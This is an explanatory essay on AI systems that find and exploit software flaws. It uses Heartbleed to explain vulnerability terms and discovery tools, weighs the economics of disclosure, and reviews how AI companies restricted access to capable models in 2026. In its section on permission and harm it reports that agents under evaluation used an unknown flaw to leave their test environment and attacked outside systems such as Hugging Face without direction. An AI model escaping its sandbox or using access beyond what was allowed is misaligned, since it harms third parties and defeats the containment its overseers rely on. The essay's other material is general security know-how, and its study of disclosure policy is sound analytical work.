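# AI systems that find and exploit software flaws: the case for studying them and how to judge the claims

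## What a vulnerability and an exploit are, and how AI systems look for them

Vulnerability research is the work of finding security flaws in software, proving that they are real and fixing them. Specialists did this by hand for decades, and later with automated tools. Since about 2024, large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have done a growing part of it. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) traces the change from 2024, when Google's Big Sleep system reported previously unknown flaws in real software, to April 2026, when Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious ones and limited access to selected partners. Finding a flaw and proving it real help an intruder as much as the software's owner, while fixing it mainly helps defenders. People have therefore long disagreed about how far to develop this ability,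 how much of it to publish and how good it has become, and they often use the same few words for different things.

### The basic terms

A bug is a mistake that makes a program behave in a way its makers did not intend. Most bugs are only a nuisance, such as a menu that opens in the wrong place. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do something the software's owner did not permit, such as reading another customer's messages or taking over the machine. Some vulnerabilities are bugs, but a design can also be insecure when every line of code does what its programmer meant.

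A suspected vulnerability is a candidate finding until someone confirms it. A proof of vulnerability is an input or procedure that shows the flaw is real. An exploit is an input or program that uses the vulnerability to get a forbidden result, such as running the attacker's own code. Every working exploit is also a proof of vulnerability, but the reverse is often untrue. For example, an input that crashes a program may show that a flaw exists without showing that anyone could gain from it.

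A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix, because the software's owner does not know of it or has not yet repaired it. An n-day is a vulnerability that is publicly known and usually fixed, but still present wherever users have not installed the fix. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and users installing it. This period is dangerous because anyone can study the published fix to learn what it repairs.

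Each disclosed vulnerability gets a numbered entry, called a CVE record, in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue. Many also get a severity rating, usually under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which scores flaws from 0 to 10. The score depends on factors such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network and what the attacker could then read, change or disrupt. The top bands are "high" and "critical". The basic score describes the flaw in general and does not account for whether a given company uses the affected feature or whether anyone is exploiting the flaw.

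Well-meaning people who find a vulnerability normally follow coordinated disclosure. They tell the maintainer, the person responsible for the software, and publish only after the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes, commonly 90 days. Lbath and colleagues point out that this practice is based on the assumption that discovery is scarce, so nobody else is likely to find the flaw while the maintainer works on it. They cite one estimate that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year.

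### Heartbleed in four steps

Heartbleed, a flaw made public in April 2014, is a good example to learn from because it is simple, fixed, and unusually well studied. It was in OpenSSL, a free software library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. OpenSSL included a feature called the heartbeat, in which one computer sends a short message and the other sends it back to show that the connection is still alive. The message contains some text and a number stating the text's length. Vulnerable versions of OpenSSL did not check that this number matched the text's actual length. Synopsys' *Diary of a Heartbleed* (2017) gives the example of a sender who supplies the word "bird" but states its length as 500. The server returns "bird" followed by whatever comes next in its memory. An attacker could get about 64 kilobytes with each request and repeat the request at will.

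Heartbleed shows the difference between a bug and a vulnerability. *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes how a missing check leads to a wrong size, which leads to a read past the end of the message, which exposes sensitive information. The missing check is the bug, and it is a vulnerability because it ultimately exposes that information.

**Suspecting it.** The flaw had been in released software for two years when two teams found it. Neel Mehta of Google found it on March 21, 2014, while reviewing the source code. Engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon, which later became part of Synopsys, found it on April 2 while trying out new features of their testing tool. Their first clue was that some of the server's replies were suspiciously large. That clue proved very little, because the extra data might have been harmless filler. A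 check missing from one line of code is also weak evidence, because the check may exist somewhere else.

**Reproducing the flaw.** The next step is to trigger the flaw on demand. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2014) devised a test that did this without taking anyone's data. They sent a heartbeat message with no text and a stated length of zero. Correct software discards such a message, but vulnerable software replied with only random padding. A reply proved that the server had the flaw, though it did not show what an attacker could get. A negative result was less reliable because their scanner recorded a server as safe whenever the test timed out. They estimated the resulting rate of missed cases at between 6.5% and 10.5%.

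**Showing what the flaw gives an attacker.** Codenomicon's engineers attacked their own services from outside. Their public account, *The Heartbleed Bug* (2014), reports that they obtained user names, passwords, emails and the secret keys that prove a site's identity. The keys were the most serious loss because whoever holds them can impersonate the site. But engineers at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, searched gigabytes of leaked memory and found no keys. Cloudflare's *Answering the Critical Question* (2014) gives a reasonable argument for why. The web server loads its keys at start-up, which places them low in memory. Requests arrive later and are stored higher up, and the flaw reads only upward. The engineers thought that stealing a key might well be impossible.

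Cloudflare then put a vulnerable server online and invited the public to try to take its key. Sullivan reported in *The Results of the CloudFlare Challenge* that two people took the key the same day, one with at least 2.5 million requests and the other with around a hundred thousand. Two more succeeded by the next morning. Restarting the server during the contest may have helped by leaving the key in reachable memory, but real servers restart too. A working exploit proves that a flaw is exploitable, but a failed attempt, by a person or an AI system, shows only that whoever tried did not succeed on that set-up.

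The repair took a few lines of code, which compare the message's stated length with its real length and discard the message if they differ. Lbath and colleagues treat passing the old test as necessary but not sufficient, because a fix must also remove the cause and leave the rest of the software working. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the common failure as patching the exploit, where a change blocks one route to the flaw but leaves others open.

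A fix protects only the machines that install it. Durumeric and colleagues found that 11.5% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were still vulnerable two days after the Heartbleed flaw was disclosed in April 2014, and 3.1% were still vulnerable in early June. A site whose private key may have been stolen also needs a new key and a new certificate. Only about 10% of the sites still vulnerable at two days replaced their certificates within a month, and 14% of those kept the same private key, so the new certificate gave them no protection against someone who had stolen it.

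Disclosure went less smoothly than the repair. Google told the OpenSSL team about the flaw on April 1, and a second report, from Codenomicon by way of Finland's national cyber security center, reached the team on April 7. The team decided that two independent discoveries made waiting too risky and released the fix that day, before several large operating system suppliers had heard about the flaw. The release turned Heartbleed from a zero-day into an n-day. Heartbleed also received two CVE numbers, one of which its holders asked everyone to ignore, so a count of CVE records may not match the number of flaws.

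### Scanners, fuzzers and solvers

Many people had run automated tools on OpenSSL before 2014. The reasons those tools missed the Heartbleed vulnerability are a fair introduction to what each tool can do.

A code scanner examines a program without running it. The simplest scanners look for patterns, such as calls to functions considered risky. Better ones trace how data moves through the program. *Heartbleed and static analysis* (Lippert, 2014), which discusses the commercial scanner Coverity, explains that data enters a program at a "source" and that certain operations on it are "sinks". The scanner issues a warning if untrusted data can reach a dangerous sink without being checked. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, fits that description exactly, but Coverity did not include it among the 151 defects it listed there, as Regehr found when he went through them with a class (*Heartbleed and Static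 Analysis*). Miller, Kupsch and colleagues (2016), in *Dealing with Code That Is Opaque to Static Analysis*, later ran scanners on the vulnerable code, and those also missed the flaw.

Makers tune scanners to raise few false alarms and finish in reasonable time, so the scanners miss some real flaws. In *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, Wheeler (2014) argues that scanners missed Heartbleed because OpenSSL's code was too tangled and indirect for them to follow. He notes that GrammaTech's scanner could trace data arriving from the network but did not do so by default because it was too slow. The scanner found Heartbleed when this feature was switched on for the right part of the code, but Wheeler reasonably does not count this as a success, since someone already had to know where to look. He also found one lesser-known free scanner, CQual++, that a user said caught the flaw with no special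 set-up, though the same user called it hard to run and interpret.

Fuzzing, by contrast, runs the program on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks whether anything breaks. Barton Miller at the University of Wisconsin began the practice in 1988. Its great advantage is that it mostly avoids what testers call the oracle problem, the task of working out the correct output for each input, because a fuzzer looks only for plainly bad events such as crashes.

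Programs often crash when they write to memory outside the proper bounds, but Heartbleed caused no crash because it only read outside them, and a program that does this usually keeps running. To catch it, a fuzzer needs a memory checker, a tool that stops the program as soon as it touches memory out of bounds. *How Heartbleed could've been found* (Boeck, 2015) describes a test a year later that combined a memory checker with a free fuzzer called AFL and found the flaw in about six hours. Boeck tried not to use what he knew about Heartbleed, though he did choose to test the vulnerable version and to target the opening message of the connection. AFL could only give a program files as input, so he also had to write a small application that passed messages between two copies of OpenSSL and replaced some with files AFL had altered. AFL's developer, mz (2015), asked on a mailing list why nobody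 had done this earlier, and whether it had been "too counterintuitive to set this up". Boeck answers that AFL was barely known in early 2014 and worked badly with the memory checker.

The deeper limit on fuzzing is the number of possible inputs. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> of them, and Wheeler calculates that a 4-gigahertz processor would need about 13.5 sextillion years to try them all. Modern fuzzers therefore keep the inputs that reach new code and alter those further. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the amount of code reached rises steeply and then levels off, with the easy parts covered well within 72 hours. Fuzzers can also run a faulty line without exposing the flaw. They had run one such line in the video library FFmpeg more than five million times before an AI agent found the flaw in early 2026.

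Symbolic execution calculates the input needed to reach a chosen point in a program instead of guessing it. *The Current State of Software Assurance Tools and Techniques* (Peisert, 2022) lists it as a separate method alongside scanning and fuzzing. The tool treats the input as an unknown and, at each branch, records the condition the input must meet, such as the first byte being 7 or the length exceeding 100. It then passes these conditions to a solver, which either produces an input that satisfies all of them or shows that none exists. A fuzzer that alters inputs at random may run for weeks on a check that only one value in four billion can pass, while a solver can often find that value at once.

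Symbolic execution breaks down when a program has too many routes to explore. Each independent yes-or-no fork doubles the count, so 40 of them give 2<sup>40</sup> routes, a little over a trillion, and a loop can add more without limit. Some conditions are also too hard to solve, particularly those involving encryption, which is designed to be hard to reverse. CSET notes that proving a program free of any exploitable state amounts to an undecidable problem, one that no algorithm can settle for all programs, and AI does not change that.

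Because each method has different weaknesses, engineers combined them. In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, the first contest between fully automated systems. The systems had to find, prove and patch flaws in programs that the organizers had prepared, and the contest showed that they could do all of this without human help. Real software is larger and messier, and a person still had to decide where to look and build the testing setup, as Boeck did for OpenSSL.

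### What a language-model agent adds

A language model on its own takes a prompt and returns a response. An agent is a language model that plans and carries out a task over many steps by running tools and reading the results. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent observes the current state, chooses an action, carries it out, and reasons about the result before choosing again. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, targets, memory and checks.

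In vulnerability research, the agent's loop starts with reading the source code, and often the comments and the published standard, to infer what the code is meant to do. This step is where the agent differs most from older tools. The Heartbleed code lacked a check, and Wheeler observes that tools that measure test coverage cannot detect missing code. Someone who knows that a heartbeat reply should contain only the data that was sent can notice the missing check, as Neel Mehta did. A language model can do the same kind of reading across far more code than a person has time for.

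Reading the code gives the agent a candidate flaw, which may well be wrong. To test it, the agent builds the program, writes an input that should trigger the flaw, runs the program on that input under a memory checker and reads the result. If nothing breaks, an earlier check may have rejected the input, in which case the agent corrects the input and tries again. If the flaw doesn't exist, the agent should drop it. Agents still use the older tools throughout. For example, an agent can write the connecting code that a fuzzer needs, start the fuzzer and sort through the crashes.

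Shi and colleagues measured how much the feedback helps. They gave agents 60 hard-to-reach points in real programs and asked for an input that would reach each one, first from the source code alone and then with a tool that reported how close an attempt had come. The average success rate across seven models in the same harness rose from 19.3% to 36.4%. The gain varied widely, from 1.7% to 23.3% for GLM-5.1 but only from 50% to 55% for Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest of the seven. A model that reads code well enough therefore seems to depend less on trial and error. Reaching a point in a program is only part of finding a vulnerability there, and a report of how close an attempt came is more helpful than knowing only whether the program crashed.

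The loop works best when a program can check the outcome, such as a crash under a memory checker or the capture of a secret. To set up the second check, the tester puts a random string where no outsider should be able to read it. If the agent returns the string, it got in. These checks take very little compute, so an agent can make thousands of attempts without a person grading any of them, and a confident but mistaken explanation does not pass. The results still need some care, because a crash can come from the agent's own test code or from calling a function in a way that no real user could.

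Flaws of logic and permission are harder to detect because nothing visibly breaks. Wheeler's example is an Apple flaw from the same year as Heartbleed, in which the company's encryption software accepted certain invalid certificates. The program ran normally, so a tester had to know the rule to see the error. In that case a public standard contained the rule, but most business software has no such document. For example, a clerk at one branch of a company might be able to open invoices from another branch. An agent can quickly demonstrate this, but whether it is a vulnerability or a convenience depends on what the company intended, and only the company can say. A planted secret helps only if someone has already decided who may read it. People therefore still have to solve the oracle problem, which is a reason to expect AI systems to look stronger on memory errors than on broken permissions,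 at least where people measure them by automatic checks.

### Finding, exploiting and attacking

Finding a flaw, exploiting it and carrying out an attack are three different achievements. Mehta found Heartbleed by reading code. The winners of Cloudflare's contest exploited it, against a server whose owner had invited them. An attack means using an exploit against somebody who has not agreed to it. Unlike finding or exploiting a flaw, it requires a target that still has the flaw, a way to reach it, and something to do with the result, usually before anyone notices. According to Wheeler, intruders used Heartbleed to get into the US hospital company Community Health Systems, and then compromised the information of an estimated 4.5 million patients. Lbath and colleagues also separate exploits from attacks. They count a working exploit as proof that a vulnerability is real, and they leave intrusion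 out of their assessment.

Records of attacks need the same care. Durumeric and colleagues searched stored network traffic from four sites and found no attempt to use Heartbleed before it became public. This is strong evidence against widespread scanning in the periods the records covered, but weak evidence against a quiet attack on a single target. The first attempt they found came 21 and a half hours after disclosure. By the end of April 2014 they had counted 5,948 attempts from 692 machines, but 3,964 of those attempts came from a single public service that people used to check whether a site was safe. Seven sources succeeded against a total of twelve machines, not counting a decoy server that the researchers were watching. Heartbleed was already public by then, so those seven did not need to find the flaw themselves.

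## The case for doing and publishing this research

The first known attempts to exploit Heartbleed came within a day of its disclosure. Those who favor finding and publishing flaws accept this drawback because they believe the flaw would otherwise have stayed in OpenSSL until an attacker found it. Many of them now want AI systems to search as much software as possible for the same reason.

### Why people want the flaws found

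A software flaw puts everyone who runs the program at risk from the time a programmer or designer introduces it, whether or not anyone looks for it. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the finders' account of a search by an AI system. Three of the flaws it found had been in the code since 1998 to 2000, despite millions of processor-hours of fuzzing and audits by teams that included Google's. Not searching would have left those flaws in place and users unaware of them.

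Owners can fix only the flaws they know about. *Patch the Planet* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of a program to help maintainers of free software find and fix flaws, reports that OpenAI's staff used the model GPT-5.5 to find a vulnerability in the browser Firefox during a safety evaluation. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, fixed it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which researchers demonstrate working exploits. According to OpenAI, five of the six registered Firefox entries were withdrawn because of the fix, and nobody exploited Firefox at the contest. OpenAI has an interest in this account, and some entrants may have had other reasons for withdrawing. But if the account is right, several groups already had exploits that depended on the same flaw, and one fix stopped them all from working.

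Attackers can run the same tools, so if honest researchers held back, the flaws that AI systems can find would be left for attackers to discover. AI companies can restrict access to their strongest models, but that doesn't protect against flaws that can be found with models anyone can use.

Building exploits is harder to justify than finding flaws, and the best arguments for it come from people who fix them. CSET notes that an exploit helps defenders test whether a fix works. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, which explains how to report flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, requires every security report to include a way to trigger the problem and calls working exploits "extremely helpful". A maintainer with a long queue of reports can use an exploit to check that a flaw matters instead of taking the reporter's word for it.

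This research can also inform policy. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the research organization RAND, examined whether governments should keep zero-days secret for their own use. The answer depends partly on how many of the same flaws their adversaries hold, but the debate relied on little more than expert opinion and indirect examples. AI policy has the same problem. Without tests of how often a model can turn a flaw into a working exploit, governments are guessing when they set rules.

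These arguments support finding flaws and telling the owner more strongly than they support publishing everything. A company can publish how many exploits its model built without publishing the exploits. OpenAI did roughly this in June 2026, when it gave counts but withheld how exploits worked where disclosure was still under way. The security company Calif went further in *An AI audit of FreeBSD*, which announces working exploits for three flaws in the free operating system FreeBSD. Calif held back the remaining flaws until FreeBSD's team released fixes. It hopes that more people will learn the techniques and help the project. That benefit is real but hard to measure, and anyone who has not updated FreeBSD bears the risk.

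### Full disclosure and Rescorla's objection

Security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish the flaws they find. In the early 1990s, people who reported a flaw privately often waited a long time for a fix, and some concluded that vendors would act only under pressure. The mailing list Bugtraq, which began in 1993, became the main venue for full disclosure, the practice of publishing everything about a flaw at once, sometimes with a working exploit. Supporters said that users had a right to know about the danger and that embarrassment would make vendors do better. Vendors replied that the practice armed attackers. In a 2001 essay, Scott Culp of Microsoft blamed published exploits for helping people write that year's worms, which are programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise that gives the vendor time to fix the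 flaw but keeps the threat of publication.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, presented at a workshop in 2004 and published in a journal in 2005, Rescorla doubted that the search for flaws was making anyone safer, even when the finder told the vendor first. He also found no good data showing that embarrassing vendors improves their software.

Rescorla compared two histories of the same flaw. In the first, an honest researcher finds it, and the vendor releases a fix and an announcement together. Attackers learn of the flaw from the announcement and break into machines whose owners patch late. In the second, an attacker finds the flaw first and uses it in secret until someone notices. The vendor then releases a fix and an announcement, and other attackers break into machines whose owners patch late, as in the first history. The first history is better because it has no period of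 secret attacks.

But if a researcher finds a flaw and keeps quiet, the second history may never happen, because nobody else may find the flaw, and then nobody loses anything. Disclosure therefore accepts a sure loss now to avoid a larger loss that may never come. Rescorla writes the condition for disclosure as p × (C<sub>priv</sub> + C<sub>pub</sub>) > C<sub>pub</sub>, where p is the chance of rediscovery, and C<sub>priv</sub> and C<sub>pub</sub> are the losses in the secret and public phases.

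The size of p depends on how many flaws there are. If a program contains a few dozen, two searchers will soon find the same ones, and each repair leaves noticeably fewer. If it contains an enormous number, neither happens. Rescorla therefore used a US government index of vulnerabilities to look for signs that flaws were becoming scarcer. He took one release each of Windows NT, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux and counted the flaws reported in each quarter after its release. He ran regressions and found no statistically significant decline for any of the four. When he grouped flaws by the year in which they entered the software, he found a clear decline only for those from 1999. He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which would mean that p was tiny and disclosure did more harm than good.

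He also considered the opposite case, in which attackers eventually find every flaw, and still thought disclosure was not worthwhile. Because people usually prefer a later loss to the same loss now, he discounted future losses. At a discount rate of 3% a year, disclosure was worthwhile only if the secret phase increased the total loss by at least 12%. At 12% a year, the increase had to be about 52%.

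Most of Rescorla's assumptions favored disclosure. He supposed, for instance, that everyone who rediscovers a flaw is an attacker. But he acknowledged that one important assumption, that people find flaws in random order, worked against it. If searchers tend to find flaws in the same order, someone else will soon find the one that the first finder kept quiet about. Thor Lancelot Simon made this objection on a mailing list in June 2004, writing that in his experience other people were likely to find the bugs he found. Rescorla replied that the question was open and that nobody had studied it enough. AI systems are more likely to undermine this assumption than any other part of the argument, because thousands of people can now ask the same model much the same question.

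Rescorla objected only to the routine publication of new examples of known kinds of flaw, and said that research into automatic discovery might well be worthwhile. His objection doesn't apply to inventing a better way for AI systems to find flaws, but it does apply to most of what a team would publish after running such a system on a thousand programs, since most discoveries, according to CSET, are variants of known patterns.

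### Whether the supply runs down

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), answered Rescorla with better data on one system. The index Rescorla used did not reliably record when a flaw had entered a program. Ozment and Schechter studied OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long put security first and whose entire history of changes is public. They traced each of 140 vulnerabilities, reported over seven and a half years, to the version that introduced it, and found that 87 were already present in the first version they studied.

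Reports of those old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. In the statistical model that best fitted the data, the expected rate fell by more than half, from 0.051 a day to 0.024, and people had found an estimated 67.6% of the old flaws by the end. But the decline was slow. Half of the reported old flaws had survived for at least 2.6 years in software whose developers were looking for them.

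This result bears on p as well as on the quality of the software. Rescorla reasoned that the chance of rediscovery can be no higher than the share of all flaws that people find in the period. For OpenBSD's old flaws, that upper limit would be about 68% over seven and a half years, far above the near-zero value his objection depends on. The actual chance could be lower, though, and the limit covers all finders, honest or not.

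Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that vulnerability reports contain no information about how hard people were searching, so fewer reports may mean fewer flaws or fewer people looking. They also chose OpenBSD because it was a favorable case. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later studied OpenBSD over 22 years and Firefox over nine, and found that both became less vulnerable with age. Together, the studies are reasonable evidence that sustained searching can improve a well-maintained program. They are much weaker evidence about neglected software, and Lbath and colleagues still describe the general question as open. In the code they could date, they saw no sign by October 2026 that AI systems were exhausting the supply of flaws.

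### A worked example

Rescorla left out the cost of finding flaws. With that cost included, finding and disclosing a flaw helps when

p × L<sub>0</sub> > L<sub>1</sub> + C

where p is the chance that attackers would find the flaw anyway and L<sub>0</sub> is the loss if they find it and use it in secret, including any further loss once the secret is out. L<sub>1</sub> is the loss among users who patch late after an announcement, and C is the cost of finding and fixing the flaw.

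Suppose, for illustration, that L<sub>0</sub> is 100, L<sub>1</sub> is 30 and C is 5. Disclosure then results in a loss of 35 whatever happens, so it is the better choice only if p is above 35%.

The 5.7% yearly rediscovery rate that Lbath and colleagues cite comes from Ablon and Bogart. If that rate stays constant, the chance that a flaw goes undiscovered for five years is 0.943<sup>5</sup>, or about 75%, so p is about 25%. The expected loss from silence is then 25, which is less than 35, so silence is better than disclosure. If the rate is 50% a year, the chance that the flaw goes undiscovered for five years is 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 3%, so p is about 97% and disclosure is much better.

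| Rediscovery per year | p over five years | Expected loss from silence | Loss from disclosure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 25% | 25 | 35 | Silence |
| 8.3% | 35% | 35 | 35 | Neither |
| 15% | 56% | 56 | 35 | Disclosure |
| 50% | 97% | 97 | 35 | Disclosure |

The break-even rate, about 8.3% a year, is not far above RAND's estimate, so a modest error in that estimate would reverse the answer. RAND studied more than 200 exploits from a private collection covering 2002 to 2016 and checked which of the underlying flaws had become public. Boeck, who ran the fuzzing test on Heartbleed, objected that nobody can calculate a rediscovery rate this way without knowing which flaws others had found and kept secret. He is right, and leaving out those secret discoveries makes the estimate too low. But p should count only attackers, and some of the outsiders who found the flaws in RAND's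 sample were presumably honest, so including them pushes the estimate up.

The rediscovery rate also depends on the period. CyberScoop reported RAND's figures as 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years. A steady 5.7% a year would give about 56% after 14 years, so the five-year figure of 25% is rough and may be too high. In a separate 2017 study, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public records of reported bugs to estimate rediscovery at 15% to 20% a year, which is high enough to favor disclosure in this example.

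The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a vendor about a flaw or keep it for spying. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if flaws are rediscovered rarely enough and last long enough, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to share one. RAND found that an exploit and its flaw last 6.9 years on average, which fits that description, though about a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half.

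AI changes the other terms too. Models that write fixes should lower C. Models that turn a published fix into an exploit raise L<sub>1</sub>, because people who patch late have less time. If L<sub>1</sub> were 60 instead of 30, disclosure would need a p above 65%, and a rate of 50% a year would still put p above that over five years. Rescorla argued that automatic updates would make disclosure more attractive by lowering the cost of the public phase, and that seems at least as true now. The condition also assumes that somebody writes a fix, which does not always happen.

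### Whether AI systems keep finding the same flaws

Nobody has measured the rediscovery rate for flaws that AI systems can find. The available evidence consists of reports from people who handle disclosures, and most of these reports suggest that the rate has risen.

In October 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, within six weeks. Someone tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended. In April 2026 Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, wrote that independent groups using language models were reporting the same still-secret issues. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* records that a second finder reported one of those flaws 33 days after the first.

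A more extreme example comes from outside free software. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how a researcher named Anand reported a flaw that let customers of an online store complete purchases without paying. The vendor replied that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. Anand asked how many others had found the flaw without reporting it. There is no public record of that number, but with eleven people reporting the flaw, it is hard to believe that the number was zero.

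The maintainers of Linux have gone furthest. In their documentation, they now tell anyone who used AI to find a bug to treat it as public, because such bugs surface among several researchers at once, "often on the same day". Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, proposed a rule of this kind in May 2026, arguing that a bug someone can find with more or less standard AI tools is, almost by definition, not secret. In his reply, *Documentation*, Tarreau (2026) mostly agreed. He had seen up to three reports of one issue within two days. But he called the claim "only 99.9% true", since he had used such tools himself and knew that skill and luck affected what they found. He wanted to allow for the rare reporter whose work nobody else was likely to repeat.

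These accounts are a skewed sample, because people write about duplicates and not about flaws that only one person reports. Linux, PHP and OpenSSL are also among the most closely examined programs in the world, and an obscure program with the same number of flaws would probably produce far fewer duplicates. Maintainers could provide better evidence, because they know when each report arrived. A rediscovery rate of 50% a year implies that about one secret report in six would have a duplicate within 90 days, while RAND's figure for the same period implies fewer than one in a hundred. A few large projects could show which is closer by publishing their counts of duplicate reports.

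For popular software, p now seems likely to be well above RAND's estimate. That would strengthen the case for disclosing flaws and weaken the case for keeping them quiet for 90 days. The OpenSSL team reasoned this way about Heartbleed in 2014, and Linux now does so by default when a reporter has used AI. People discuss the bug in public, where more of them can help, and the reporter keeps the input that triggers it private unless a maintainer asks for it. This is a sensible compromise, although public discussion still shows attackers where to look before a fix exists.

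### Permission, disclosure and harm

Researchers broadly agree that even someone with a good reason to look for flaws needs the owner's permission or a private copy of the target, should normally report flaws through coordinated disclosure, and should not harm anyone else while testing. Researchers can easily get a private copy of free software such as FreeBSD, but usually not of someone else's website. To test a website, they therefore depend on the owner's permission, often given through a bug bounty program that pays for reports and sets limits on testing.

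Calif's work on FreeBSD shows that getting permission can help even when the law does not require it. After reporting several flaws, Calif noticed how stretched FreeBSD's volunteers were and asked them what would help. The team told Calif where to concentrate, and Calif agreed to send only flaws it believed to be high or critical in severity, keep its reports short and offer patches as suggestions. It reported 15 bugs and says that many were fixed within days of being reported. OpenAI's program also begins with the maintainer, who decides which patches to accept and how to handle disclosure. Engineers from the security company Trail of Bits check every security issue first, because the models still produce many false alarms.

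Avoiding harm to third parties takes more care with an agent than with a scanner. Durumeric and colleagues could test strangers' servers for Heartbleed because they had designed a message that took no data. An agent chooses its own steps, and its operator may not foresee them. Lbath and colleagues report that in July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI used an unknown vulnerability to leave their test environment. The agents then attacked several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No one had directed them to. Testers therefore have to contain such agents as well as choose a legitimate target.

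The law only partly protects researchers. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization, with no general exception for research. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make that kind of system or its users safer. Looking for flaws in order to extort the owner does not qualify.

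The policy was still in the department's manual for prosecutors in 2025, but Congress had not written it into the statute, so the department could change it on its own. The policy also does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing.

Portugal amended its cybercrime statute in December 2025 to give researchers similar protection. They escape punishment if they do only what is needed to find a flaw, cause no damage, and promptly tell both the system's owner and the national cybersecurity center. They may not seek any gain beyond their normal pay, and they have ten days after the flaw is fixed to delete any data they obtained. These conditions are stricter and more detailed than the American ones, but a researcher who meets them can rely on a statute instead of a prosecutor's policy.

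## The case for holding models and exploits back

Most people who want to restrict capable models agree that somebody should find the flaws, but they want defenders to look first. If attackers and defenders receive the same model on the same day, attackers can use its findings immediately, while defenders still have to write fixes and get millions of people to install them.

### Why defenders should go first

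Experts who build exploits take years to train and can work on only a few at a time. A model can work for everyone who has access to it, including people who could not build an exploit themselves. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked the model to find flaws that let an outsider run code on a machine over a network, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This is an anecdote from the company that makes the model, and its engineers are not typical beginners. But if the result holds more widely, the number of people who can build a serious exploit no longer depends on how many have been trained to do it.

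According to Carlini and colleagues, the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic did not train it specifically for this. The same improvements, they say, made the model better at writing fixes. A developer can't easily remove the ability to exploit flaws and keep the ability to fix them, so it has to control who uses the model and for what. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the long run, as happened with fuzzers, which also caused alarm when people first used them at scale. But they think attackers could gain more in the short run if AI companies release such models carelessly.

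Installing fixes is the slowest step for defenders. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points to hospitals and public utilities, which often cannot take a system offline to update it. In a 2024 survey it cites, of 150 respondents who work with industrial equipment, only 15% of organizations applied fixes at least monthly. About half cited a lack of staff or expertise, and about half cited the cost of downtime. Restricting the model is an attempt to keep Rescorla's p, the chance that an attacker finds the flaw, low until the owner has repaired it and users have installed the fix.

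### Model, exploit and flaw details

A developer can withhold the model, an exploit, or the details of a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. People tend to argue about all three at once, although the case for withholding each is different.

Withholding the details of an unfixed flaw is the least controversial restriction, since coordinated disclosure already requires it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed, so the company described most of them only in general terms. It promised to publish the details no later than 135 days after reporting each flaw to the software's owner.

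An exploit for a flaw that already has a fix is a harder case, because publishing it helps both attackers and defenders. Holding it back mainly stops attackers who can't build their own from the published fix. That group shrinks as capable models spread, so holding these exploits back is probably becoming less useful.

Withholding a model keeps back every exploit it could write, including exploits for software that nobody has searched yet, but it also keeps back the fixes. The withholding has no natural end date, and in practice the protection lasts until another developer releases a comparable model. One good reason to start with narrow access is that a developer can widen it later but cannot always narrow it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that a company running a model on its own servers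 can monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company permanently loses those options.

### How companies and the US government restricted access in 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it only to participants in Project Glasswing. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Broadcom among the launch partners. Participants were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in widely used free software. Anthropic offered them $100 million in usage credits and gave another $4 million to groups working on free software security. According to IAPS, more than 40 organizations besides the launch partners received access, but Anthropic did not publish the full list.

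The reason for the restriction was narrower than much of the coverage suggested. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, and less about its ability to find complex flaws.

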